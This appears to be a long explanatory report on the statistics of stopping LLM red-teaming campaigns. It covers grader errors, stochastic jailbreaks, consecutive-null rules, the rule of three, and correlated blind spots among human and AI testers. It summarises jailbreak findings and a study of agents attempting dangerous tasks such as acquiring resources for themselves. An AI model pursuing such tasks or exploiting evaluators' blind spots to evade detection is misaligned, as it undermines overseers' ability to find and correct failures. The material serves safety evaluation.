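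The misses in biology evidently aren't spread evenly. If they were, even a jailbreak that worked every time would appear to work only 67% of the time, too rarely to count as universal, yet Timm and colleagues found ten universal biology jailbreaks in an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Uneven misses can be worse for a stopping rule. The team may catch a randomly missed failure the next time it occurs, but a kind of failure that the grader never recognises stays off the list however many sessions the team runs.

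The team also has to decide whether a partly successful attack counts as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six graders, counts it as one. One of the graders, JADES, scores each answer and uses cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75. An answer that scores 0.5 is a success if there are two verdicts, success and failure, but a partial success if there are three. A team that records only full successes would log a null session where a team that also counts partial successes would log a discovery.

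Some attempts never get a proper verdict, including calls that returned an error, responses that the provider blocked, and answers that hedged while partly complying. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, found that red-teaming software routinely records these attempts as failed attacks, and confirmed the problem in their own evaluation of the tool PyRIT. They expect this to hide the model's most serious failures in particular, because an attack that is working is more likely to trigger a block or a half-compliant answer. They recommend recording a separate "unscoreable" result. Under a consecutive-null rule, an unscoreable session should neither extend nor break the run of nulls until a person has read the transcript.

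Graders can also report successes that didn't happen. Noumi and colleagues estimate that simple graders, which look for certain words in the answer, catch 90% of real successes but also flag 30% of harmless answers. If 5% of attacks really succeed, about six of every seven reported jailbreaks are false. A false report that looks new restarts the count, so the team may keep testing when nothing is left to find.

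### One safe answer is not a safe prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time will look safe in 99 out of 100 single tests. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out, 392 attempts with such a prompt have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

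The researchers also gave an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 160 supposedly forbidden requests without a jailbreak. They made each request 50 times, with the model set to give more varied answers, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% after making each request once. The two studies used different graders, and the requests included the doubtful political ones, so neither figure is a good measure of harm. The gap still suggests that asking once would have missed many successes.

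Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, examined how much harm can lie behind an apparently safe answer. They gave 100 harmful requests to Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. For each request, they identified the 100 most likely first tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer. They then made the model start with each token in turn and sampled up to 100 continuations.

For some requests, the most likely opening led to no harmful continuations. But for 53.1% of these requests on Gemma 3, 68.1% on Gemma 4 and 34.5% on Qwen 3.8, at least one other opening led to a harmful answer half the time or more. A team that saw only answers with the most likely opening would probably record these prompts as safe.

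An ordinary user would see harmful answers much less often, because Zhou and Wang forced the models to use openings that the models might rarely choose themselves. When the researchers weighted the openings by how often Gemma 4 would normally choose them, the average risk for a plain request was about 3.5%. They also relied on a single AI grader. Even so, a red team that samples only one answer to each request could miss failures that a persistent user would eventually find.

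The remedy is to send each prompt several times and count those repetitions as part of one session. Sending one prompt 50 times tests that prompt more thoroughly, but it doesn't count as 50 null sessions.

### When the model changes

Developers sometimes fix failures while the red team is still working. Suppose sessions 21 through 30 are null, and the developer updates the model after session 28. The team has ten null sessions in a row, but only the last two tested the version that the developer will release.

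Even a small update is a reason not to keep the earlier eight, because an improvement in one area doesn't guarantee that the others have stayed as safe as before. In tests by Timm and colleagues, the number of universal biology jailbreaks found with expert guidance fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the numbers stayed similar or rose, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall.

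It is safer to restart the count after any change to the model, its standing instructions or its filters. The team can keep its list of categories and retest the old failures first. The developer can restart less often by applying fixes in batches, but each updated version still needs its own null run.

Results from before and after an update may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must represent the same kind of quantity, and each must measure it accurately. One study broke the first condition when it reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. It scored the first method on the best of 392 answers to each request, but the second on a single answer.

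Grader errors can violate the second condition even if the grader is equally accurate on both models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it tends to miss harmful answers from the first model and flag harmless answers from the second, it could report harmful-answer rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. A developer could therefore mistake a change in the style of a model's answers for an improvement in safety.

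The paper exempts red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, because a single transcript can show that a failure is possible. But a developer who compares null runs must meet both conditions. Forty null sessions on a new model are not better evidence than twenty on the old one if the team has meanwhile switched from day-long sessions to single prompts, merged its categories or changed its grader.

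## Calculating the chance of stopping too early

Once a team has defined a session and a new failure, it can calculate how likely a run of null sessions is to occur by chance. The calculation depends on one number, the discovery probability, the chance that the next session will reveal a failure category the team has not yet seen. Nobody knows this number during a real campaign, but a team can calculate how a stopping rule would perform across a range of plausible values.

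### How luck produces a null run

Suppose the discovery probability, *d*, is 0.2. The next session has an 80% chance of being null. If it is null, the same failures remain, so with the same testers and the same model *d* is still 0.2 for the session after that. The chance that both are null is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the chance that three in a row are null is 51%. In general, the probability that every session in a given stretch of *r* sessions is null is (1 − *d*)ʳ. This assumes the sessions are independent, which they may not be if the testers share blind spots.

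If *d* is above zero, there is still something to find, so stopping is a type I error. The table shows the chance that the next few sessions would all be null anyway, and how many null sessions in a row it takes for that chance to fall below 5%.

| Discovery probability | One null | Three nulls | Ten nulls | Run length for under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
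| 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by *d*, so halving the discovery probability roughly doubles the run of nulls a team needs. Three consecutive nulls are fairly unlikely only in the top row, where half the sessions still produce a new finding and few teams would consider stopping.

Most people expect these percentages to be lower. Peter DePaulo, a marketing research consultant, describes a medical clinic that could afford one focus group of ten patients, all of whom were satisfied, and then imagines that a moody staff member annoys one patient in ten. A random group of ten would include none of the annoyed patients 35% of the time, which surprised even the quantitative researchers who saw the figure. DePaulo suspects people assume a one-in-ten problem is almost sure to turn up in ten tries.

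DePaulo also suggests a correction for people who are hard to reach. If members of a group are half as likely as others to enter the sample, the researcher should treat the group as half as common. A red team can do the same for failures that are hard to recognise. If its grader misses half of the real failures at random, a discovery probability of 0.1 is effectively 0.05, and the run it needs rises from 29 sessions to 59.

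The 51% in the table is the chance of three nulls when *d* is 0.2. The chance that a campaign with three nulls is unfinished is different, because it also depends on how many campaigns were unfinished to begin with. Suppose 100 teams each run three more sessions. Half of the campaigns are exhausted, and the other half have a discovery probability of 0.2. All 50 exhausted campaigns produce three nulls, and so do about 26 of the others, so about 26 of the 76 teams that stop (34%) do so too early. If 90 of the 100 campaigns were unfinished, the share would be 82%. The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it examined, so the second figure may be closer to the truth for red-teaming.

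Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, apply the same formula to an organisation's collection of cases where its written rules mislead an AI system. Each case may reveal a consideration that the rules left out. If many considerations remain undiscovered and the cases are varied, a long run of cases with nothing new is unlikely. But Li and Zhao warn that such a run does not by itself prove the list of considerations complete, because it reflects the cases the organisation happens to have met.

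### Checking after every session

The formula applies to a stretch that the team picks in advance, such as the next three sessions. A team with a consecutive-null rule instead checks the record after every session and stops the first time a run of nulls appears, so there are many more chances for one to occur by luck.

Suppose a model has so many failures that half of all sessions find a new one, however long the team continues. The chance that any three given sessions are all null is 12.5%. But a campaign of 20 sessions has a 79% chance of including three nulls in a row, and the first such run ends, on average, at session 14. A three-in-a-row rule would therefore usually stop this campaign within 20 sessions, even though half of all sessions would still be finding new failures.

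The 10+3 rule does better because it ignores runs in the first ten sessions, but a run of three still appears within sessions 11 to 20 in 51% of campaigns. The ten-session minimum means that a premature stop leaves fewer failures undiscovered. It doesn't make the three nulls that follow more reliable, and in a real campaign it probably makes them less reliable, because the discovery probability falls as the team finds the easy failures, which makes null runs more common.

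Longer runs have the same weakness. If every session has a 0.2 probability of a discovery, a given stretch of 14 sessions has a 4.4% chance of being all null. But a team that checks after every session has about a 60% chance of seeing such a run within 100 sessions.

Each discovery resets the count of nulls to zero and creates another chance of stopping too early. If that chance is 5% after each of 30 discoveries, the team gets past all 30 only 21% of the time. To keep the error for the whole campaign at 5%, the team would have to cut the chance after each discovery to about 0.17%. With *d* at 0.2, that means waiting for 29 nulls in a row instead of 14. The required run only roughly doubles because each extra null session multiplies the risk by 0.8.

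*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested stopping rules on image classifiers whose faults were all already known. The main test used 10,000 images, 1,196 of them mislabelled by the classifier. The procedure checked the images one at a time, starting with those the classifier was least certain about, and stopped when a rule's condition was met. Two of the rules required 50 or 100 correct images in a row. Two others required the share of faults in the last 10 or 20 images to fall below 5%. Since one fault in 20 is already 5%, these could be met only by 10 or 20 correct images in a row, so all four are consecutive-null rules.

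| Correct images in a row | Images checked | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 30.1% |
| 20 | 23.5% | 79.0% |
| 50 | 32.9% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 56.1% | 98.8% |

The ten-in-a-row rule stopped with more than 800 faults still to find, and about a third of the next 1,700 images contained one. At that rate, any given ten images have less than a 2% chance of all being correct, but someone who checks after every image can expect to see ten correct in a row within about 170 images. When Shen and colleagues presented the images in random order, their 20-image rule stopped almost immediately.

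These runs contain no faults, whereas a red team's null run may include faults the team has already found. An image classifier is also much simpler than a language model. The test is still useful because it checks several run lengths against a complete list of faults, which no red team has.

Shen and colleagues argue that testing should stop when the chance of finding a fault falls below the cost of one more check divided by the value of one more fault. They valued a fault at 20 checks, so the break-even chance was 5%. Under that assumption, the 50-in-a-row rule gave the best balance of cost and value among the rules they compared, even though it missed 118 faults.

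Null runs are an expensive way to confirm that testing has reached this point. Suppose a red-team session costs $1,000 and a new failure category is worth $1 million to the developer. The break-even discovery probability is then one in 1,000. If *d* were at that level, it would take 2,995 sessions to bring the chance of an all-null run below 5%. Those sessions would cost about $3 million, or three times the value of one discovery. The ratio is about the same for other prices, because the required run is about 3/*d* sessions and the break-even *d* is the cost of a session divided by the value of a discovery.

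Statisticians have methods that allow for repeated checking. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) describes a model-evaluation framework whose statistical guarantees hold whatever the reason for stopping. For example, a user can stop once they are confident that a model's performance is above or below a chosen threshold, or once more data would add little precision. These guarantees apply to measured performance, so they could help a red team estimate how often known attacks succeed, but not how many failure categories remain unseen.

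### Common failures and rare ones

The calculation so far uses one number to represent everything left to find. But real failures differ greatly in how often they turn up, and the common ones tend to appear first, so a stopping rule can end testing too early. Suppose a campaign tests a model with 30 failure categories. Twenty are common, each with a 0.3 chance of appearing in any given session, and ten are rare, each with a 0.02 chance.

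After ten sessions, the team can expect to have missed 0.6 of the common categories (20 × 0.7¹⁰) and 8.2 of the rare ones (10 × 0.98¹⁰). It will have found about 21 categories, nearly all of them common. The expected number of new categories per session falls from about six in the first session to 0.33 in the 11th, so the search looks nearly over to the team.

A team using 10+3 would stop at session 13, the earliest possible point, in 42% of such campaigns. At that point it would have missed about eight of the ten rare categories on average. The chance that it had found everything is negligible, so practically all of these stops are type I errors.

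Suppose the team continues until it has found all the common categories and eight rare ones remain. A session is null only if it finds none of the eight, which has a probability of 0.98⁸, or 85%. The next three sessions are all null 62% of the time. As the team finds more of the rare categories, a rule with a fixed run length becomes less reliable.

| Rare categories left | Discovery probability | Next three sessions all null | Run length for under 5% |
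|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.149 | 62% | 19 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 78% | 38 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 89% | 75 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 94% | 149 |

A team that starts with eight rare categories left and stops after three null sessions in a row has well under one chance in 10,000 of finding them all first. If it instead required a run long enough for the last category, 149 null sessions, repeated checking would add little risk of stopping too early, because such a run is very unlikely while several categories remain. Requiring about two more null sessions would cover the risk from all the earlier stages.

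A team is more likely to stop too early when fewer categories remain to be found, but it also misses fewer of them. If it stops with one category left, it has found 29 out of 30. This makes the error less serious if the categories are about equally harmful, but not if the missing one is the failure that the campaign was set up to find.

Using the average frequency underestimates the number of sessions needed. The 30 categories in the example have an average chance of about 0.21 per session. If every category had exactly that chance, 28 sessions would be enough to find them all 95% of the time. With the actual mixture, it takes 262. Van Rijnsoever likewise found in the simulated interview studies that when codes differed in frequency, more sources were needed than a formula with equal frequencies predicted.

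The largest interview study that Squire and colleagues re-examined had the same long tail. The last tenth of its codes, about 36, took 44 interviews to appear, so null interviews must have been common long before the last new code appeared.

### The rule of three

When a red team has had no successes, it can use a simpler calculation. Let *p* be the chance that one session succeeds. The chance that *n* independent sessions all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the largest value for which this chance is at least 5%. For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 sessions without a success give an upper bound of about 1%.

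Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from the newly popular keyhole operations. A surgeon who has had no deaths or complications in 100 patients has shown only that the risk is probably below 3%. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

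For shorter runs, the exact upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Ten sessions without a success give a bound of 26%, and three give 63%. The same formula bounds the discovery probability after a run of null sessions, provided the team picked the three sessions in advance. After three nulls in a row, more than half of further sessions could therefore still reveal a new failure.

Repeated checking raises the chance of stopping too early less here than it does under a consecutive-null rule. A campaign with no successes is a single null run, so there is only one chance to pass by luck. The problem returns if the developer fixes each failure and starts the count again. Suppose ten updated versions each still fail in one session in 100, and the team requires 299 clean sessions. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

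*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The rule also applies to subgroups, but only when calculated from the subgroup's own numbers. If a red team ran 600 clean sessions and 60 of them were in Spanish, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.5% overall but 5% for Spanish.

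The upper bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the record, but readers may mistake it for an estimate. The drug-safety guide warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly argues that cautious bounds can lead to poor decisions when people use them in further calculations. Suppose a developer has tested one risk 30 times and another 3,000 times, without a failure in either. The bounds are about 10% and 0.1%. If the developer weighted the risks by these bounds, the first would get 100 times the weight of the second, only because it had been tested less. The paper recommends combining the record with whatever else is known about how likely the failure is.

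### What a clean benchmark can certify

Kaur applies the zero-success calculation to benchmarks of harmful requests. Kaur calls it "false certification" when a model that does produce harmful answers gives none during the test. The table gives the probability of this for several harm rates, assuming the prompts are roughly independent. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

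| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

If a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 100, 520 clean answers would be very unlikely, so a clean result is good evidence that the harm rate is lower. If the rate is one in 1,000, the same result would occur 59% of the time. Keeping the chance of false certification below 5% takes 299 prompts at a rate of one in 100 and 2,995 at one in 1,000. Seven of the eight sets have at least 299 prompts, but none has 2,995.

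Kaur's paper and Barker's definition label their hypotheses in opposite ways. Kaur's starting hypothesis is that the risk is acceptable, so passing an unsafe model is a type II error, while Barker would call it type I. The mistake and its probability are the same either way.

Two theorems in Kaur's paper describe the most a clean result can show. They derive a boundary harm rate from three choices: the largest number of prompts anyone could feasibly run, how much safer an acceptable model must be than an unsafe one, and how far a clean result must shift the odds between the two. Some feasible number of clean prompts can shift the odds that far if the harm rate is above the boundary, but not if it is below. With at most 100,000 prompts, and an acceptable model that fails half as often as an unsafe one, the boundary for just doubling the odds is about one in 72,000.

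A team can change which side of the boundary a harm falls on. The harm rate depends on the testers and the grader as well as the model. A grader that also counts borderline answers raises the rate, and better attacks can raise it further. For very rare harms, Kaur considers these improvements more useful than adding prompts.

The required shift in the odds depends on how bad each mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A clean result must then shift the odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 100 and a safe one on one in 200, this takes 915 clean prompts. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 9,204, and if they are 100 times lower, it takes 92,097. A regulator who initially thought the model was probably unsafe would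 need more.

Kaur also finds that 520 prompts with no observed harm are stronger evidence than one observed harm whenever the unsafe model's harm rate is above about one in 750. At a rate of one in 100, they provide 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale.

If an unsafe model gives harmful answers at a rate of one in 100, it would produce about five in 520 prompts, and the safer model would produce two or three. A single harmful answer is fewer than expected from either model, so it still favours the safer one, though less strongly than no harmful answers would. One harmful answer counts against the model only if the unsafe rate is set below about one in 375.

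None of this applies when the question is whether a model can produce a certain output at all. One harmful answer that the team can reproduce nearly settles that question, but finding none is almost no evidence that the model can't produce one, since a capable model might rarely show the capability. A search for a universal jailbreak is closer to this case, because one confirmed success shows that such a jailbreak exists but no number of failed attempts can rule it out.

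### From one attempt to many

These bounds describe a single attempt, but attackers can try repeatedly. After 520 clean prompts, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who sent 100 similar prompts would have a 44% chance of at least one harmful answer. A developer therefore needs to say how many attempts a safety claim covers.

The calculation is more complicated for tasks with several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studied tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Complete successes are too rare to observe directly, so evaluators often divide such a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state just before each one.

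Suppose the agent tries each of four milestones ten times and always fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts it could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

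The reason is that 40 failures are still consistent with a success rate of nearly 9% at every milestone. An agent that loses its progress when it fails must pass all four in a row, which at that rate happens in about six of every 100,000 tries from the beginning. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, at any point among its attempts.

Even these figures hold only if the agent succeeds no more often in real use than it did from the prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that the milestone tests do not check it.

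## Testers who share blind spots

The calculations so far mostly treat sessions as independent. But testers often work for the same company, read the same papers and use the same AI model to write their attacks, so when one of them misses a failure, the others are more likely to miss it too. The interview researchers' error therefore also applies to red-teaming, and in one respect it is worse there.

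Dependence between testers causes two problems. First, it makes long null runs more common than the simple formula predicts, which a team can correct for by running more sessions. Second, it can create a blind spot, a failure category that no member of the tester pool (the people or AI systems a campaign draws its testers from) would find, however many sessions they ran.

### Null runs from weak teams

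Suppose half of all red teams find a new failure in 33% of their sessions and the other half in 7%. The average discovery probability is 0.2, as in the earlier examples, where the chance that a given 14 sessions were all null was 4.4%. Here that chance is 0.4% for a strong team and 36% for a weak one, or 18% on average. Weak teams produce nearly all of the null runs, and a team can't tell from the run alone whether it is weak or has finished.

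Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*, which is the correlation between the results of two sessions by the same team. It is about 0.11 in this example. The beta-binomial model handles the more realistic case in which teams differ by degrees. Each team's discovery probability comes from a beta distribution with mean *d* and parameters *α* = *d*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and *β* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*. The chance that *r* sessions in a row are null is then

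*β*/(*α* + *β*) × (*β* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1) × … × (*β* + *r* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *r* − 1).

With *d* at 0.2 and *ρ* at 0.1, the first three factors are 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. They rise because each null session makes it more likely that the team is weak. The product of 14 factors is about 15%, more than three times the figure for independent sessions.

| Correlation between sessions | Chance of 14 nulls | Run length for under 5% |
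|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 9.7% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 33 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 129 |
| 0.3 | 35% | about 990 |

At a correlation of 0.3, about one team in six has a discovery probability below 1%. Such a team has some chance of discovery, but no affordable campaign would distinguish it from a blind team.

Kaur describes a quicker correction called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts or sessions in a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation within a cluster. Dividing the total by the design effect gives an effective sample size. If a benchmark's 520 prompts come in families of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

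The design effect is an approximation based on variances, and Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model. For fourteen sessions by one team, the design effect gives an effective size of about six and a 26% chance of an all-null run, compared with 15% under the beta-binomial model. The design effect also limits the effective size of one team's sessions to 1/*ρ*, or ten, so the chance would never fall below 11%. In the beta-binomial model, it falls below 5% after 33 sessions.

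Spreading the sessions over more teams takes less testing than adding sessions. With the same correlation of 0.1 within each team, seven unrelated teams that run two sessions each would all find nothing only 5.2% of the time. A developer needs a value for *ρ* to make this calculation, but Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found none that reported how far the results depended on one another.

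### The floor under a null run

Now suppose that one failure category remains. With probability *b*, it lies outside the pool's reach. Otherwise, each session finds it with probability *d*. The chance that *r* sessions in a row are all null is

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)ʳ.

The second part shrinks towards zero as the run grows, but the first stays constant. The table uses 0.2 for both *b* and *d*.

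| Nulls in a row | Chance without blind spots | Chance with blind spots | If missed, chance that it is a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 61% | 33% |
| 14 | 4.4% | 23.5% | 85% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 20.1% | over 99% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 20.0% | over 99% |

Bad luck is a more likely reason than a blind spot for missing the category after three null sessions. After 14, a blind spot is much more likely, and further sessions with the same testers mostly help rule out bad luck, which is already improbable.

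Imagine 100 campaigns, half of them exhausted and half with one category left. Without blind spots, about 52 would record 14 further nulls and stop, two of them too early. With these blind spots, about 62 would stop, 12 of them too early. Requiring more nulls would bring the total down toward 60, but ten of those campaigns would still stop too early. A team can't estimate *b* from its own null run, because a blind spot and an exhausted campaign produce the same record.

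Adding a second pool of testers can help. If one pool runs 28 sessions, the chance of missing the category is still 20%. If two pools run 14 sessions each and their blind spots are unrelated, the chance falls to 5.5%. If the second pool is also blind to half of what the first can't find, the chance is 11%. If the pools share every blind spot, using the second is no better than running more sessions with the first.

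Interview studies have blind spots too. Researchers who recruit at one clinic won't hear from people who avoid clinics, however many interviews they do. But they can limit their conclusion to the people they sampled, as Moldovan and Moldovan did with their single hospital department. The error is worse in red-teaming because the conclusion is about the model, and a developer can't limit the model's attackers to people who think like its testers. A red team that borrows only the count of nulls also omits Glaser and Strauss's search for contrasting groups, which gives some protection against blind spots.

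### Programs written apart that failed together

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write programs from one specification. The programs run side by side and vote on the answer. The method depends on the programs making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

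Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence system. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in 1,000.

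But two or more programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply fewer than 130 such inputs. On two of these inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and many were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers.

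Students at different universities still made the same mistakes. All the common faults that the researchers had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities. Experience did not help much either, as the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other people's programs. The experiment used one small problem, and the programmers mostly had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

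People can make the same mistake without any contact because some parts of a problem are harder than others. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies this idea to finding faults, which is closer to red-teaming. Let *θ* be the chance that a method misses a particular fault. Two independent applications both miss it with probability *θ*². Averaged over all faults, *θ*² is larger than the square of the average *θ* whenever some faults are harder to find than others. On average, a second tester using the same method therefore finds a smaller share of the missed faults than the first tester's detection rate would suggest, even if the two never meet.

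Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs and trained students either to read the code or to test how the program behaved. The results of 27 code readers and 36 testers gave the chance of missing each fault, and Littlewood and colleagues used these chances to calculate what pairs of people would miss.

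| Who looks for faults | Missed in the first program | Missed in the second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although testers were the weaker group on their own. One fault shows why, since 34 of the 36 testers missed it but only 15% of the code readers did. It would take 34 testers to have the same chance of finding that fault as one code reader. If a manager used only testers, ten in a row would miss it more than half the time.

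### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making extra versions cheap. Red teams can also run many AI attackers and graders cheaply, but this adds independent testers only if the models make different mistakes.

Different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. In a set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models,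 even when their companies and designs differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. A red team whose grader resembles the target could therefore miss failures that the two share.

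Kim and colleagues ran a simulation that comes close to measuring a floor. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have had no interview from any of the 20. With language models, about 20% had none, and the share hardly fell as the number of firms grew. An applicant whom every firm rejects is like a failure that every tester misses. The comparison isn't exact, since every firm was probably right to reject some applicants who were a poor fit.

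*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows the design effect in real data. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In an earlier test, reported in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, though a few of those questions may have had faulty answer keys.

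Mixing models from different families, the obvious remedy, did not reliably reduce shared misses in a test of 15 models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) inferred each model's judgements from its internal activity and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of the false claims. With a second method of inferring judgements, shared misses rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

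Gorbett and colleagues explain this with a formula. If two models miss a fraction *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term depends only on how good each tester is, so switching to a different kind of tester barely helps if the new one is much less skilled. Suppose two testers each miss 20% of failures, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses. Together they miss 8.8%. If the team replaces one of them with a tester who misses 40%, but whose misses are uncorrelated with the other's, the pair misses 8%.

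These studies measure wrong answers, not missed jailbreaks, so their percentages don't estimate *b* for a red team. But they make it hard to assume that using several models in a campaign reduces *b* to zero.

### AI attackers that repeat themselves

A red team may also use a single model to generate all its attacks, which can produce an enormous number of attacks with little variety. Training can reduce that variety further. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacker and a defender learned from playing against each other for four rounds. The follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), reports that the attacker's range narrowed. A defender trained this way can look secure because the attacker no longer produces other kinds of attacks.

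In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so a team doesn't always have to choose between success and variety.

Picking the attacker with the highest success rate can be a mistake. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attempts by AI models to break into the same deliberately vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs, which makes it the better choice for a team that wants to find as many weaknesses as possible. Without that kind of variety, a null run is weak evidence that there is nothing left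 to find.

### When the target outclasses the attacker

Testers in a pool can also share a lack of ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 models so that these would not refuse to attack, and set them against 29 targets. Each attacker used methods modelled on those of human red-teamers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

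More capable attackers succeeded more often. Against any one target, success depended on the capability gap between the two models, and it fell sharply once the target was ahead. The researchers measured this gap as the difference between the two models' scores in log odds. On their median curve, an attacker that scores the same as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 50% succeeds on about 7% of requests if the target scores 73%, and on a little over 1% if the target scores 88%.

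A developer who keeps the same attackers while its models improve should expect longer null runs from each new model, even if a stronger attacker could still break it. The weaker attackers may still find some failures. But if their chance of finding one in a session falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the null run needed to keep the chance of missing it below 5% rises from 14 sessions to 149. A developer who doesn't know that the chance has fallen will stop far too soon.

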